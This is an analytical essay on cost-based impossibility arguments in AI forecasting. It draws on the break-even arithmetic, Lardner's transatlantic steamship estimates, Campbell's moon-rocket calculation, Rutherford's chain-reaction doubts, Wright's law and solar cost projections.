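# How much weight cost-based impossibility arguments deserve in AI forecasting

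## What a cost-based impossibility argument says

A cost-based impossibility argument starts from costs, prices or physical requirements and concludes that a technology can never be worth building or using. Engineers and economists have made such arguments about steamships and moon rockets, and more recently about artificial intelligence. For AI, they usually argue that each better system costs so much more than the last that developers will eventually have to stop building better ones.

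Forecasters like these arguments because it is easier to look up a price or an energy requirement than to predict how ingenious future engineers will be. Some of the arguments proved right. Others failed, although their arithmetic was sound, because they relied on assumptions that soon stopped holding.

### The break-even condition

The arithmetic is nearly always the same. A technology has a fixed cost, which the builder pays once, and a unit cost, which somebody pays again at every use. It is worth having if the value of all its uses at least equals the two costs together:

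V ≥ F + c × N

Here V is the total value of all uses, F the fixed cost, c the unit cost and N the number of uses. If every use has the same value v, and v is larger than c, the condition becomes N ≥ F / (v − c). If v is smaller than c, each use adds to the loss, so no number of uses can meet the condition.

Suppose a machine costs $100 million to develop and $8 each time it runs, and that people will use it 10 million times over its life, with each use worth $12 to them. The total value is $120 million and the total cost is $180 million, so the machine costs $60 million more than it is worth. It would need 25 million uses to break even.

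The reasoning goes back to the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who wanted to know when a bridge is worth its cost. His *On the measurement of the utility of public works* (1844) is one of the founding texts of cost-benefit analysis. The encyclopedia entry *Dupuit, Jules* explains that he measured a bridge's benefit by the most its users would have paid, not by what they did pay. By this measure, a machine can be worth building even if its owner loses money. If the machine has 30 million uses, its value is $360 million and its cost is $340 million. If competition holds the price at $11 per use, the owner takes in only $330 million.

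Drawing on Dupuit, Romer (1994) also argues in *New goods, old theory, and the welfare costs of trade restrictions* that introducing any new good must have a fixed cost, since otherwise every valuable good would already be in use everywhere. The absence of a product is therefore poor evidence that it is not worth its cost.

### Four meanings of "impossible"

People who call a technology impossible on grounds of cost may mean any of four things, and they often slide from one to another.

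The strongest claim is that a technology cannot work at all, however much anyone spends on it. This claim has little to do with cost, though writers who argue from cost sometimes state their conclusions with the same certainty.

A cost-based impossibility argument claims that a technology cannot work at a tolerable price, which is weaker than claiming that it cannot work at all. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) make this distinction in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical AI that matches people at almost all mental tasks. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give less than a 1% chance to AI that does nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less by 2043, and they point out that this is a much higher bar than superhuman AI that is expensive to run. Citing their figure as a forecast that machines will be unable to do the work therefore misstates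 their claim.

Another kind of claim is that a technology is not yet cost-effective. This claim depends on today's values of F, c and N, so it can be true and still be little evidence about what will happen in ten years. The forum post *Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado* reproduces an example from Dourado, an economist. As a teenager with Windows 98 and a dial-up modem, Dourado streamed a clip of a surfer at about one frame per second and thought, "This is never going to work." Dourado was right that streaming worked badly then, but wrong to conclude that it always would. He tells the story as a caution about his own doubts over AI.

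The last claim is that a technology will not repay its present investors. American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (2026) makes this kind of claim about large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. The essay does not dispute that the models have value, but it argues that the value is too small to justify an industry that needs trillions of dollars for very large general-purpose models. It predicts that the boom will collapse if customers do not provide enough revenue.

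The technology can survive such a collapse. If the first owners of the machine with 10 million uses go bankrupt, a second owner might buy it for $30 million. Each use would still bring in up to $4 more than it costs to run, or up to $40 million in all. The second owner could therefore make a profit and keep the machine in service, even though the first investors had lost most of their money.

### The five premises

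An argument that goes from "this does not break even" to "this will never happen" usually needs five premises. Each premise holds something constant, and the example shows how much one of those things would have to change for the conclusion to fail.

| Premise | What it holds still | A change that is enough by itself |
|---|---|---|
| The design stays as it is | F and c as today's design sets them | A new design that costs $40 million to develop |
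| The unit cost stays as it is | c | $2 per use instead of $8 |
| The uses are those already known | The list of uses that make up V | 5 million further uses worth $20 each |
| The quantity demanded stays as it is | N | 25 million uses instead of 10 million |
| Nobody builds what does not pay | The step from "does not pay" to "will not happen" | A backer willing to lose $60 million |

These are large changes, and a sceptic could fairly call any one of them unlikely. But they can happen together, in which case each can be much smaller. A unit cost of $5 and 15 million uses would together be enough.

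Falling unit cost and rising quantity also tend to cause one another. For many products, unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative output doubles, a pattern called the learning curve. A lower cost allows a lower price, which leads to more uses and so more output. The price elasticity of demand measures how strongly buyers respond, as the percentage change in the quantity bought for a one percent change in price. When it is above one in size, a lower price raises total spending. An argument that allows for a small fall in unit cost but holds the quantity fixed is therefore less generous than it looks.

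The premise about known uses is easy to miss, because an estimator can only add up the uses on the list. Romer shows how much such a premise can affect an estimate. Economic models usually assume that the set of goods never changes, and on that assumption the share of national income lost to a tariff is about the square of the tariff rate, so a 10% tariff costs roughly 1%. If the model lets trade bring in new goods, the loss from the same tariff can reach twice the rate, or 20% of national income.

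The premise that nobody builds what does not pay can fail because governments build for prestige or defence, companies build because they fear a rival, and investors misjudge what will pay. Conversely, Dupuit's bridge may be worth more than it costs, yet private investors may not build it if no toll would recover the cost.

### From "no known design" to "no design"

Many of these arguments go wrong at a single step. The people making them show, often correctly, that every design they know of costs more than it is worth, and then conclude that every possible design does.

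Physicists have made a well-documented version of this mistake, with reasoning far tighter than in any cost estimate. A no-go theorem is a proof that physicists cannot reach some goal. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, treats such a proof as a contradiction between the goal and a set of assumptions, some physical, some mathematical, and some unstated. The contradiction shows that the goal or at least one assumption must be given up, but not which. Physicists have often given up the goal. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that the symmetries of space and time could not combine, except trivially, with the internal symmetries of particles, and their theorem stopped most work on the question. Within seven years three groups had combined the two kinds of symmetry. Coleman and Mandula had taken a particular kind of algebra for granted, and the three groups used a more general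 one. None of the groups mentioned the theorem in their first papers, because they were working on other problems.

The physicist John Bell drew a harsher conclusion from a similar case. In 1932 John von Neumann published a proof that seemed to rule out any deterministic theory underlying quantum mechanics, but in 1952 David Bohm produced one. In *On the Impossible Pilot Wave*, Bell (1982) suspected that "what is proved by impossibility proofs is lack of imagination". That is too strong as a general rule, and Bell made an exception for proofs about local causality, which still seemed to hold. Dardashti also reports a later reply by Jeffrey Bub, who thinks that Bell misread von Neumann and that the proof established something important.

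A cost estimate is weaker than a theorem because its premises are measurements and guesses, and it covers only the designs the estimator knew about. A cost floor is a level below which the unit cost cannot fall, whatever the design or scale of production. If the floor is above the value of the most valuable use, the technology will never pay, and the argument is conclusive. Physics sets some floors, but they tend to be far below current prices. Putting a kilogram into low orbit takes about nine kilowatt-hours of energy, or roughly a dollar's worth of electricity. The rest of a launch price comes from the rocket's design and how its makers build and run it.

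Without a floor on cost, generalizing from known designs to all designs is ordinary induction. It deserves some weight if many capable people have long searched hard for an alternative, and very little if the estimator costed only one design. Dardashti suggests reading a no-go theorem, at least at first, as a guide to which assumptions one might change. That seems the right way to read a cost argument too.

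### The vocabulary of AI costs

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The text is split into tokens, each about as long as a short word or part of one. Developers spend most of the effort on training, and measure it as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to create the model. Running the finished model is called inference. Each use takes computing power, and companies usually charge for it by the token. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

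These terms fit the break-even condition fairly well, though loosely in places. Training belongs to F, inference belongs to c, and N is the number of tasks that people give the model. Research and development also belongs to F, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*, a broad survey of the evidence on AI, that it accounts for most of AI companies' spending on compute. They also describe how developers now improve results by letting a model compute for longer before it answers, which increases capability by raising c.

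Forecasters can use two regularities to estimate what a training budget buys. The first is the scaling law, a fitted formula for how a model's prediction error falls as its size, data and training compute grow. In the usual fits, each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same percentage of the remaining reducible error, so each successive cut of that size requires ten times as much compute as the last. The second is algorithmic progress, which counteracts this by reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year and that algorithmic efficiency improves two- to sixfold. Multiplied together, these equal a ten- to thirtyfold increase in effective compute each year.

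A forecaster who extends the trend in training compute is assuming, often without saying so, that somebody will keep paying for it. Training compute grows fivefold a year and chips get cheaper much more slowly than that, so most of the growth has to come from bigger budgets. Bengio and colleagues estimate that a frontier training run costs about $500 million in computing alone and that the next generation will cost $1 billion to $10 billion. They warn that if revenue disappoints, companies may cut spending sharply, which would slow the growth in compute and make progress depend more on algorithms. Algorithmic progress might slow too, since the experiments behind it also run on company compute.

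Arguments about this cost often appear in longer lists of doubts. In 2023, Arjun Ramani, an economics journalist, and Zhengdong Wang, an AI researcher, published one such list in The Gradient, *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*. Most of it concerns other obstacles, such as robotics, regulation, and the tendency of the slowest sector to hold back the whole economy. Ramani and Wang say they want to temper expectations, and they do not rule out explosive growth. Their cost argument takes up a few lines. They write that another tenfold increase in compute would need hundreds of billions of dollars more in hardware, and they quote the research firm SemiAnalysis, which called this "not practical" and doubted that models could grow so large "given current error rates".

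The words "given current" state the premise about design openly, which most such arguments don't do. Ramani and Wang also allow that computing may keep getting cheaper, but they give a reason to doubt it, which is that engineers may have used up the easy gains in hardware. The weak point is "not practical", which assumes that nobody will spend the money. Bengio and colleagues report that by early 2026 Meta had announced plans to spend $65 billion on computing infrastructure and OpenAI $500 billion. Companies may not spend all they announce, and the data centres will serve inference and research as well as training, but companies were by then planning on the scale that SemiAnalysis had dismissed.

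Elsewhere in the survey, Ramani and Wang warn against judging AI by a predetermined set of tasks, because its real impact may depend on tasks nobody has thought of. They intend this as caution about AI's prospects, but it applies equally to any estimate of V, which leaves out the same tasks.

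## Arguments that assumed today's design

Estimating the resources a machine will need requires assuming a particular design. Estimators usually choose the best machine in service, perhaps somewhat enlarged, so their result applies only to that machine and similar ones. Dionysius Lardner used this approach to estimate how far a steamship could travel, Ernest Rutherford to judge whether atoms could yield useful power, and J. W. Campbell to calculate how large a moon rocket would have to be. All three got a good deal right but drew conclusions much broader than their calculations supported.

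### Lardner and the direct steamship

By 1835 steamers ran regular services round the British coast and as far as Corfu, but no company ran them across the Atlantic. Lardner, an Irish lecturer and writer on science, tried to calculate how far a steamer could travel on one load of coal. His chapter *Steam Navigation* (1835) begins with fifty-one voyages by Admiralty steamers between Falmouth and Corfu, which averaged 7¼ miles an hour. He assumed marine engines burned 10 pounds of coal per horsepower per hour, so at that speed a ship needed about 138 pounds per horsepower to cover 100 miles.

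He then calculated that a ship for long voyages should have one horsepower for every four tons of tonnage (a measure of the ship's volume) and could carry 1½ tons of coal per horsepower. He thought the best ship for the purpose would have a tonnage of 800 to 1,000, engines of 200 to 250 horsepower, and 300 to 400 tons of coal. The coal would take it 2,400 miles in average weather. After holding back a quarter of a ton per horsepower for emergencies, he arrived at a limit of about 2,000 miles, which is less than the distance of more than 3,000 miles from Bristol to New York.

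Lardner based these figures on real voyages, and he knew that they might change. The engine builder Joshua Field had told a parliamentary committee that marine engines burned only 8 pounds, but Lardner preferred his own higher figure. He reported that Welsh coal was nearly one and a half times as strong as the northern English coal in his calculation. Applying that ratio to his own limit gives 3,000 miles, or 3,600 if the ship also burns its reserve, so the chapter contained almost all the information needed to show that a steamship could reach New York.

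People have disagreed ever since about what Lardner concluded from this. Kennedy's *The History of Steam Navigation* reprints a newspaper report of a lecture Lardner gave in Liverpool in December 1835. According to the report, he called the direct voyage "perfectly chimerical" and said people might as well talk of a voyage to the moon. He also said there was no doubt that steamers could reach the United States in stages, by way of Newfoundland or the Azores, and he tied his limit to "the present state of the steamboat".

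Lardner returned to the subject in August 1836, at the British Association for the Advancement of Science's meeting in Bristol. The Times reported his example of a 1,600-ton ship with 400-horsepower engines, which would need 1,348 tons of coal and have to carry 1,748 tons in all. (The report also gives 2⅓ tons of coal per horsepower, which would make only 933 tons, so either Lardner or the reporter made a mistake.) He put the longest possible run at 2,080 miles. In place of a summary of the lecture, the Association referred readers to an April 1837 article in the Edinburgh Review, which made a milder claim. The article called a "permanent and profitable" direct service highly improbable with the engines of the day, but accepted that a steamer might sometimes manage the crossing.

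Once steamers were crossing regularly, Lardner's claim changed again. A later edition of his book, *The Steam Engine Explained and Illustrated*, describes long ocean voyages as a question "not of practicability, but merely of profit". In the 1851 edition he denied ever having called the crossing physically impossible. Scientific American's *Scientific Papers* (1853) defended him, saying he had doubted only whether such a service could succeed commercially without a large government subsidy. The Spectator criticised him that December, recalling his changing defences and citing a critic who had found a passage in the sixth edition saying that a steamer could go 2,500 miles without recoaling but not 3,500.

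The denial is partly fair. Lardner did not say that steam could never cross the Atlantic, and his Liverpool remarks concerned the steamboats of 1835. But the defence that he had only ever questioned whether the crossing would be profitable fits the 1837 article much better than the lectures, in which he argued that the ship would run out of coal.

### The square-cube reply

Isambard Kingdom Brunel, engineer of the Great Western Railway, was by then designing a ship for this voyage. He had explained his reasoning in a January 1836 report to the ship's promoters. A ship's capacity grows with the cube of its dimensions, while water resistance grows only about with the square. A ship twice as long, wide and deep therefore holds eight times the coal but meets roughly four times the resistance, so at the same speed it can go about twice as far.

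Let T be a ship's tonnage and R its range, which is the coal carried divided by the coal burned per mile. The coal carried grows in proportion to T. Lardner assumed that the size of the engines, and so the coal burned per mile, must too. R is then the same for every ship, which is why he could apply a limit derived from small mail steamers to ships of any size. The Edinburgh Review article explicitly applied the conclusion to a vessel "whatever may be her power and tonnage". If Brunel was right, the coal burned per mile grows only as T to the power ⅔, and R grows as the cube root of T.

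Brunel attended the Bristol lecture and pointed out errors in the figures, but he persuaded few in the audience. His ship, the Great Western, left Bristol on 8 April 1838 and reached New York 15 days and 5 hours later, after 3,223 miles. *The Steamship Great Western* (Farr, 1963) gives the coal on board as 600 tons, of which the ship burned just under 457, leaving about 143. Some accounts give the remainder as 200 tons, probably because the chief engineer at first thought he had 660.

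Brunel's rule explains only a small part of this margin. The Great Western's tonnage was 1,340, about 50% more than that of the ship Lardner recommended, and by the cube-root rule that increase adds only about 14% to the range. Lardner's formula predicts a range of about 2,160 miles for a ship with the Great Western's 600 tons of coal and 450 horsepower. At the rate it actually burned coal, the ship could have gone about 4,200 miles. Most of the difference comes from the engines, which burned roughly 6.2 pounds per horsepower per hour instead of 10, and from a speed of 8.8 miles an hour instead of 7¼. These comparisons are rough because horsepower ratings were loose at the time and the ship also used sails. The Edinburgh Review article had said that a successful ship would need to get 50% more work out of its coal than the best engineers could manage. The Great Western did slightly better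 than that, measured against Lardner's 1835 figure.

Lardner had therefore assumed that engine efficiency and the ratio of power to size would stay constant, but both changed. In 1838, ordinary improvements in engines mattered more than the square-cube rule, which became more important as ships grew. Most retellings emphasize the rule because it is elegant.

Lardner was roughly right about small ships. The Sirius, a coastal steamer of about 700 tons that a rival company had chartered, took 19 days to reach New York and arrived a few hours before the Great Western. It had left Cork with 400 tons of coal, and by the end the crew were burning cabin furniture. Another small ship that tried the route that year had to refuse cargo in winter to make room for fuel. A larger ship, the Liverpool, turned back for more coal six days out.

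### Whether the steamships paid

The claim that direct steamers would not be profitable without a subsidy held up better than the claim about coal. The company that owned the Liverpool and the one that chartered the Sirius had both left the Atlantic trade by 1841. The Great Western Steamship Company lasted until 1846, when its second ship ran aground and it could not afford the repairs. Samuel Cunard's line, which had a government contract to carry the mail, survived. According to Farr, the Great Western's owners offered the Admiralty a monthly service for £45,000 and lost to Cunard, who offered thirty round voyages for £60,000.

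Cunard's contract terms come to £2,000 a voyage. In 1843 the Great Western made five voyages at a total cost of £25,600, or about £5,100 each, so a contract on those terms would have covered about 40% of the expense. A payment of that size could easily determine which companies survived.

An unsubsidised steamer could still make money. In the same year, without a mail contract, the Great Western took in £33,400 and made a surplus of £7,800, having cost about £53,000 to build. Its owners failed because they had only one ship for most of the company's existence, spent heavily on an ambitious second one and then lost the use of it. Cunard began with four ships and could promise regular sailings, which both passengers and the Post Office valued. The evidence fits a weaker version of Lardner's later position, that the business was marginal in its first decade and a subsidy did a lot to make it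 dependable.

Greater size did not guarantee a profit either. Brunel's Great Eastern of 1858 could carry 4,000 passengers when most ships carried about 400, and it had enough range. Time called it the "grandest failure" of a century of Atlantic steam because it never covered its costs. Brunel's rule describes how coal and resistance change with size, but it does not include passenger demand.

### Campbell's moon rocket

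In 1941, the Canadian mathematician J. W. Campbell published "Rocket Flight to the Moon" in the *Philosophical Magazine*. He calculated that a rocket would need to weigh about a million tons at take-off for every pound it carried to the moon and back. Nobody could build a rocket that large, so the trip seemed impossible.

His conclusion depended on a law that does hold for every rocket. A rocket gains speed by throwing gas backwards, and it has to carry the gas it has not yet thrown. If m₀ is the starting mass, m₁ the final mass, Δv the total change of speed the trip requires and u the speed of the exhaust, then

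m₀ / m₁ = e^(Δv / u)

The ratio is exponential, so a modest change in either speed can change it a thousandfold. Fred Hoyle, in *Exploring the Solar System* (1950), singled out exhaust speed as the overwhelming factor in a rocket's performance. Campbell's million tons per pound is a ratio of about two billion, so Δv was about 21.5 times u.

The trip itself requires a far smaller multiple. Leaving the Earth takes a speed change of about 12.5 kilometres per second, including ordinary losses to gravity and air. Landing on the moon and leaving it takes about 5.5. On the way home, the rocket approaches the Earth at about 11 kilometres per second and has to lose all of that speed. The total speed change is 29 if it brakes with its engines, or about 18 if it uses a heat shield and lets the atmosphere slow it down. The table gives the ideal ratio of take-off mass to returning mass for each case,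 before allowing for the weight of tanks and engines.

| Exhaust speed | Engines brake the return (29 km/s) | Air brakes the return (18 km/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.35 km/s, a poor rocket | 2 billion | 600,000 |
| 2 km/s, the German V-2 of 1942 | 2 million | 8,000 |
| 3 km/s, kerosene and oxygen | 16,000 | 400 |
| 4.4 km/s, hydrogen and oxygen | 700 | 60 |

Moving down one row in the table, from the poor rocket to the V-2, cuts the ratio a thousandfold if the engines do the braking. Using a heat shield instead, with the V-2's exhaust speed, cuts it by a further factor of about 250.

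The required take-off mass also depends on how the rocket climbs. Near the ground, a rocket accelerating upward at 1 g uses half its thrust to counter gravity, and a slower climb wastes a larger share. At the V-2's exhaust speed, each 14 kilometres per second lost to gravity multiplies the take-off mass by about a thousand. Arthur C. Clarke, who discussed the paper in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), thought Campbell's mathematics impeccable and blamed his assumptions, in particular a wasteful path and an acceleration so low that the rocket burned most of its fuel countering gravity.

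Staging works differently, because without it the trip is impossible for a rocket of any size. Suppose the empty tanks and engines weigh a tenth as much as the fully fuelled rocket. Even with no payload, the mass ratio can't exceed ten, so the rocket can't gain more than 2.3 times its exhaust speed. A staged rocket drops its empty tanks on the way, so the remaining fuel has less mass to accelerate. With six stages of that construction, kerosene fuel and a heat shield, the ratio of 400 in the table rises to about 1,400. Staging was already known in 1941, since the American rocket pioneer Robert Goddard had patented a staged design in 1914.

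The Saturn V that carried Apollo 11 in 1969 weighed about 2,900 tonnes, and the capsule that came back weighed about five, a ratio of roughly 600. The rocket burned hydrogen in its upper stages, and the capsule had a heat shield for its return. The crew left the main ship in orbit round the moon and took only a small lander down, so they did not have to lift the fuel for the journey home off the lunar surface. Even if only the three astronauts and their rock samples count as payload, the ratio is about 12,000, and Campbell's estimate is still more than 100,000 times too high.

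Campbell could have made an error this large without being careless, because the rocket equation puts his assumptions in an exponent. Lardner's range depends on coal consumption in simple proportion, so an assumption that was wrong by about a third made his answer wrong by a factor of two. An error of the same size in the rocket equation's exponent can make the answer wrong by a factor of thousands. Readers should want to see an estimate of this kind run with several values of each input before giving the headline number much weight.

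### Rutherford and the chain reaction

In September 1933 Rutherford told the British Association that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He had discovered the atomic nucleus and ran the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, where John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei in 1932 by firing protons at them.

The reasoning behind this was an energy balance. When a proton does split a lithium nucleus, the reaction releases about 17 million electronvolts (MeV, the usual unit of energy for single particles), far more than the proton brought with it. But nearly every proton misses. Nuclei are tiny, they repel protons because both have a positive charge, and a proton passing through solid matter soon loses its energy to the electrons around the nuclei. If each proton carries energy E, a fraction p of them causes a reaction,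 and each reaction releases Q, then the process yields net energy only if

p × Q > E

At least one in about 70 protons of 0.25 MeV has to cause a reaction to release as much energy as the protons carry. Cockcroft and Walton's rate at that energy was on the order of one in a billion, so they put in roughly 15 million times as much energy as they got out, before counting losses in the equipment.

This part of Rutherford's argument still holds. Nobody has built a power station that works by firing a beam of protons at a cold target, and the reasons are the ones he had in mind. James Chadwick's discovery of the neutron in the same laboratory in 1932 did not overturn the argument by itself. A neutron has no charge, so nuclei do not repel it, and it can travel through matter until a nucleus absorbs it. But experimenters had to make each neutron by firing other particles at nuclei, which succeeded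 just as rarely.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled to London, read the newspaper report and noticed that the energy balance assumed every reaction had to be triggered separately. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reactions would supply the neutrons to trigger more.

If each reaction causes k further reactions on average, one starting neutron produces 1 + k + k² + … reactions in all. When k is below one, this adds up to 1 / (1 − k), so a k of 0.99 gives a hundred reactions. That is far too few if making the first neutron takes a billion MeV and each reaction releases 200 MeV, because breaking even would take five million reactions. Once k reaches one, however, the sum has no limit, and the output no longer depends on how inefficiently the first neutron was made. In the break-even condition, the energy needed to start a reaction then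 counts toward F instead of c.

Szilard had a gap in an argument and no working design. He applied for a patent in 1934 and spent years looking at the wrong elements. Only in December 1938 did Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, find the evidence that neutrons split uranium. Each split releases about 200 MeV and two or three fresh neutrons. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago got k just above one in December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's remark. (A bomb also required uranium that nobody could separate cheaply, a cost that only a wartime government would meet.)

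In 1933 it was reasonable to think atomic power unlikely within a decade, because nobody knew of a reaction with the right property. Rutherford's mistake was to generalize from "these processes", which he understood better than anyone, to every transformation of atoms. He may have been less certain than he sounded, since Maurice Hankey, a senior British official, recalled that Rutherford had privately advised him to keep an eye on the subject.

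### Does the bound cover every design?

A reader can test an argument of this kind by sorting the terms of its calculation into laws of nature, measurements of present machines, and choices by the designer, then checking whether the bound survives when the choices change. If it does, it covers every design; otherwise it covers only the one analysed, and the calculation does not support the words "never" and "impossible".

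Often a limit holds for one class of machine but not for others. The energy in chemical fuel, for instance, caps exhaust speed at about 5 kilometres per second for all chemical rockets, including ones that nobody has designed. The cap doesn't apply to ion engines, which use electricity to reach 30 kilometres per second or more but push far too weakly to lift off from the ground. A forecaster can rely on such a limit as long as the question concerns the same class of machine. To assess a claim like the AI researcher Tim Dettmers's that GPUs will soon stop improving, a forecaster needs to check whether the limit applies to computing hardware in general or only to GPUs as engineers now build them.

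An argument that fails the test can still be a useful guide to timing. The direct steamship arrived a little over two years after Lardner's Liverpool lecture. The chain reaction came nine years after the argument against it, and the moon landing came twenty-eight years after Campbell's. Someone who had read Campbell as saying "not with this rocket, and not soon" would have been right for a generation. But these three cases cannot show how often such arguments fail, because people remember them for failing.

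## Arguments that assumed today's unit cost

A technology can become affordable without a new design as its makers get better at building it. The Great Western's engines worked on the same principle as the ones Lardner had measured, but burned nearly 40% less coal for the same power. A cost-based impossibility argument that multiplies today's unit cost by the number of uses leaves out such gains, which range from negligible to enormous depending on the technology. Researchers have collected cost records for dozens of ordinary products, so a forecaster has some basis for judging how large the gains will be.

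### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, proposed that the cost of an aeroplane falls as a power of the number already built. Economists have since applied his rule to whole industries. If X is cumulative output (every unit made so far) and a is the cost of the first unit, then the cost of the latest unit is

C = a × X^(−b)

When output goes from X to 2X, cost goes from a × X^(−b) to a × (2X)^(−b). Dividing the new cost by the old one leaves 2^(−b), which does not depend on X. Each doubling therefore removes the same share of the cost, and that share is the learning rate:

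learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

With b = 0.32, each doubling leaves 80% of the cost, so the learning rate is 20%.

Suppose a device costs $100 to make, buyers will pay $10 for it, and factories have made 1,000 so far. Its cost has to fall tenfold. After d doublings the cost is (1 − learning rate)^d of its starting level, so the number of doublings needed is

d = ln 10 / −ln(1 − learning rate)

| Learning rate | Doublings needed | Growth in cumulative output | Years, if cumulative output grows 25% a year |
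|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.3 | 1,300-fold | 32 |
| 15% | 14.2 | 18,000-fold | 44 |
| 10% | 21.9 | 3.8 million-fold | 68 |
| 5% | 44.9 | 33 trillion-fold | 139 |

If unit cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, the industry reaches the required cost after about 1.3 million devices, an ordinary number for a factory product. If it falls 5%, the industry would have to make 33 quadrillion, or about four million for every person alive. Two forecasters could therefore agree on today's cost, the value to buyers and Wright's law, and still disagree about whether the device will ever pay for itself, because they assume different learning rates.

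How quickly a product gets cheaper also depends on how many units have already been made. An industry that has made 1,000 units can double its cumulative output many times, but after a billion units the next doubling may take decades. Old products therefore get cheaper slowly even when their learning rate is high.

### Who pays for the early units

Until the cost reaches $10, every device sells at a loss. At the 20% rate, making the 1.3 million devices costs about $18.7 million and buyers pay $12.8 million for them, so someone has to fund a loss of about $5.9 million. A sceptic who assumed that each device would still cost today's $100 to make would expect a loss of $115 million. Once the cost falls below $10, a maker who could keep the price at $10 would recover the loss by about the 4.2 millionth device.

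Makers often can't keep prices high as their costs fall, because rivals copy the improved methods and undercut whoever paid for them. Something similar seems to happen between countries. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) found in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* that when installing solar or wind power is unusually expensive or cheap in one country, the cost there drifts back towards the world average over about five to seven years. They think the likely reason is that installers learn from one another across borders. If so, a country that subsidises early units is also paying for knowledge that other countries soon get free.

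The money for expensive early units has come from several places. Satellite builders bought solar cells from 1958 because they had few other ways to power a satellite for years, and the Japanese and German governments later subsidised rooftop panels. American taxpayers paid for the early bombers and armoured cars of the Second World War. Customers with an unusual need require the least subsidy, since they do not regard the early units as overpriced. Without such customers, a forecaster has to ask whether some government or investor wants the technology badly enough to cover the loss.

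### How well the law forecasts

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law and five other formulas on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. One was a generalised version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year regardless of output. Another was Goddard's law, in which cost depends only on annual output. For each technology, the researchers fitted each formula to the data up to a past year and compared its forecast with the actual costs in later years.

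Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that it was dropped. The differences in accuracy among the remaining laws were about a tenth as large as the differences in predictability among technologies.

The errors also grow the further ahead the forecast looks. From data ending in 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, give or take a factor of two. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with an expected error of about a factor of five either way.

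*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) tested how wide the error bars on cost forecasts should be. It used a version of Wright's law that gives a range of future costs based on how steadily a technology has improved so far. In about 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies, made from past data and reaching up to 20 years ahead, the actual errors closely matched the predicted errors.

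These tests do not show that most things get cheaper. Way and colleagues classify the vast majority of technologies as having roughly constant costs after inflation. The tests also leave out products that failed in their first few years, because those products weren't on the market long enough to have good cost records. Assuming a constant unit cost is therefore a reasonable first guess for a technology with no record, but a poor one for a technology whose cost has fallen steadily for a decade or more.

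### Whether output causes the fall

The main objection to Wright's law is that output and time usually rise together. Suppose cost falls at a steady rate m each year for reasons unconnected with production, while cumulative output happens to grow at a steady rate g. Then C is proportional to e^(−mt) and X to e^(gt), and eliminating t gives

C ∝ X^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law with b = m/g, even though production did not cause the fall in cost. Solar module costs have fallen about 12% a year while solar output has grown about 44% a year. Together these rates give a learning rate of about 22%, whether or not anyone learned anything by making panels. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts from Wright's law and Moore's law nearly always err in the same direction and by similar amounts, so comparing forecasts does little to show whether production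 lowers costs. Causation can also run from lower prices to higher output.

War production offers a way round this problem because military need determined how much was ordered. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) gathered American records from the Second World War: 152 monthly series of labour hours for ships, aircraft and vehicles, unit costs for more than 500 military products, and price indices for army contracts. Output rose steeply and then fell, which let them separate its effect from that of time. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had collapsed by the following spring, but the labour hours per car kept falling.

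When Lafond and colleagues considered only cumulative output, they found that labour hours fell about 20% with each doubling, the same figure Wright had reported. When they allowed for a separate trend over time, the effect of a doubling shrank to about 14%, and for the 500 products it shrank from about 7% to 4%. The time trend accounted for a third of the fall in labour hours and 54% to 60% of the fall in the two sets of prices, so they concluded that time and cumulative output matter about equally.

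The evidence is good but not decisive. Military research was also growing fast, and there are no monthly figures for it by product. In the contract data, the effect of output disappears when each branch of the army gets its own time trend. The factories also mostly repeated fixed designs, which makes learning easier than in an industry that keeps changing its product.

The split between production and time matters most to someone who hopes to lower a technology's cost quickly by buying a lot of it. If half of an apparent 20% learning rate is due to the passage of time, a government that ordered everything at once would need about 20 doublings of cumulative production, instead of 10, to cut the cost tenfold. The split matters less to someone asking whether the cost will stay where it is, because it will fall in either case.

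### Solar panels and the official projections

Baumgärtner and Farmer estimate that solar electricity now costs roughly a ten-thousandth of what it did in 1957. The cost had already fallen about a thousandfold by 2005, but the people who modelled the world's energy system for governments expected the decline to slow. They used integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy and the climate. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change relies on these models.

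Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of installed solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected declines averaged 2.6% a year and were all below 6%, but costs actually fell 15% a year. Over the decade, the average projection implied a total fall of 23% and the highest a fall of less than 46%, while costs fell by about 80%. A simple Wright's law forecast published in 2010 came much closer.

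Many of the models also contained Wright's law, but the modellers had added limits, including an assumed cost floor, partly because the models would otherwise have switched the whole world to solar implausibly fast. Actual costs then fell below one floor after another. No one had measured a physical basis for these floors, and they could only raise the projected costs. Some teams would object that they had published projections under stated conditions, not forecasts, and Way and colleagues accept the distinction. But governments were using the numbers to decide what they could afford.

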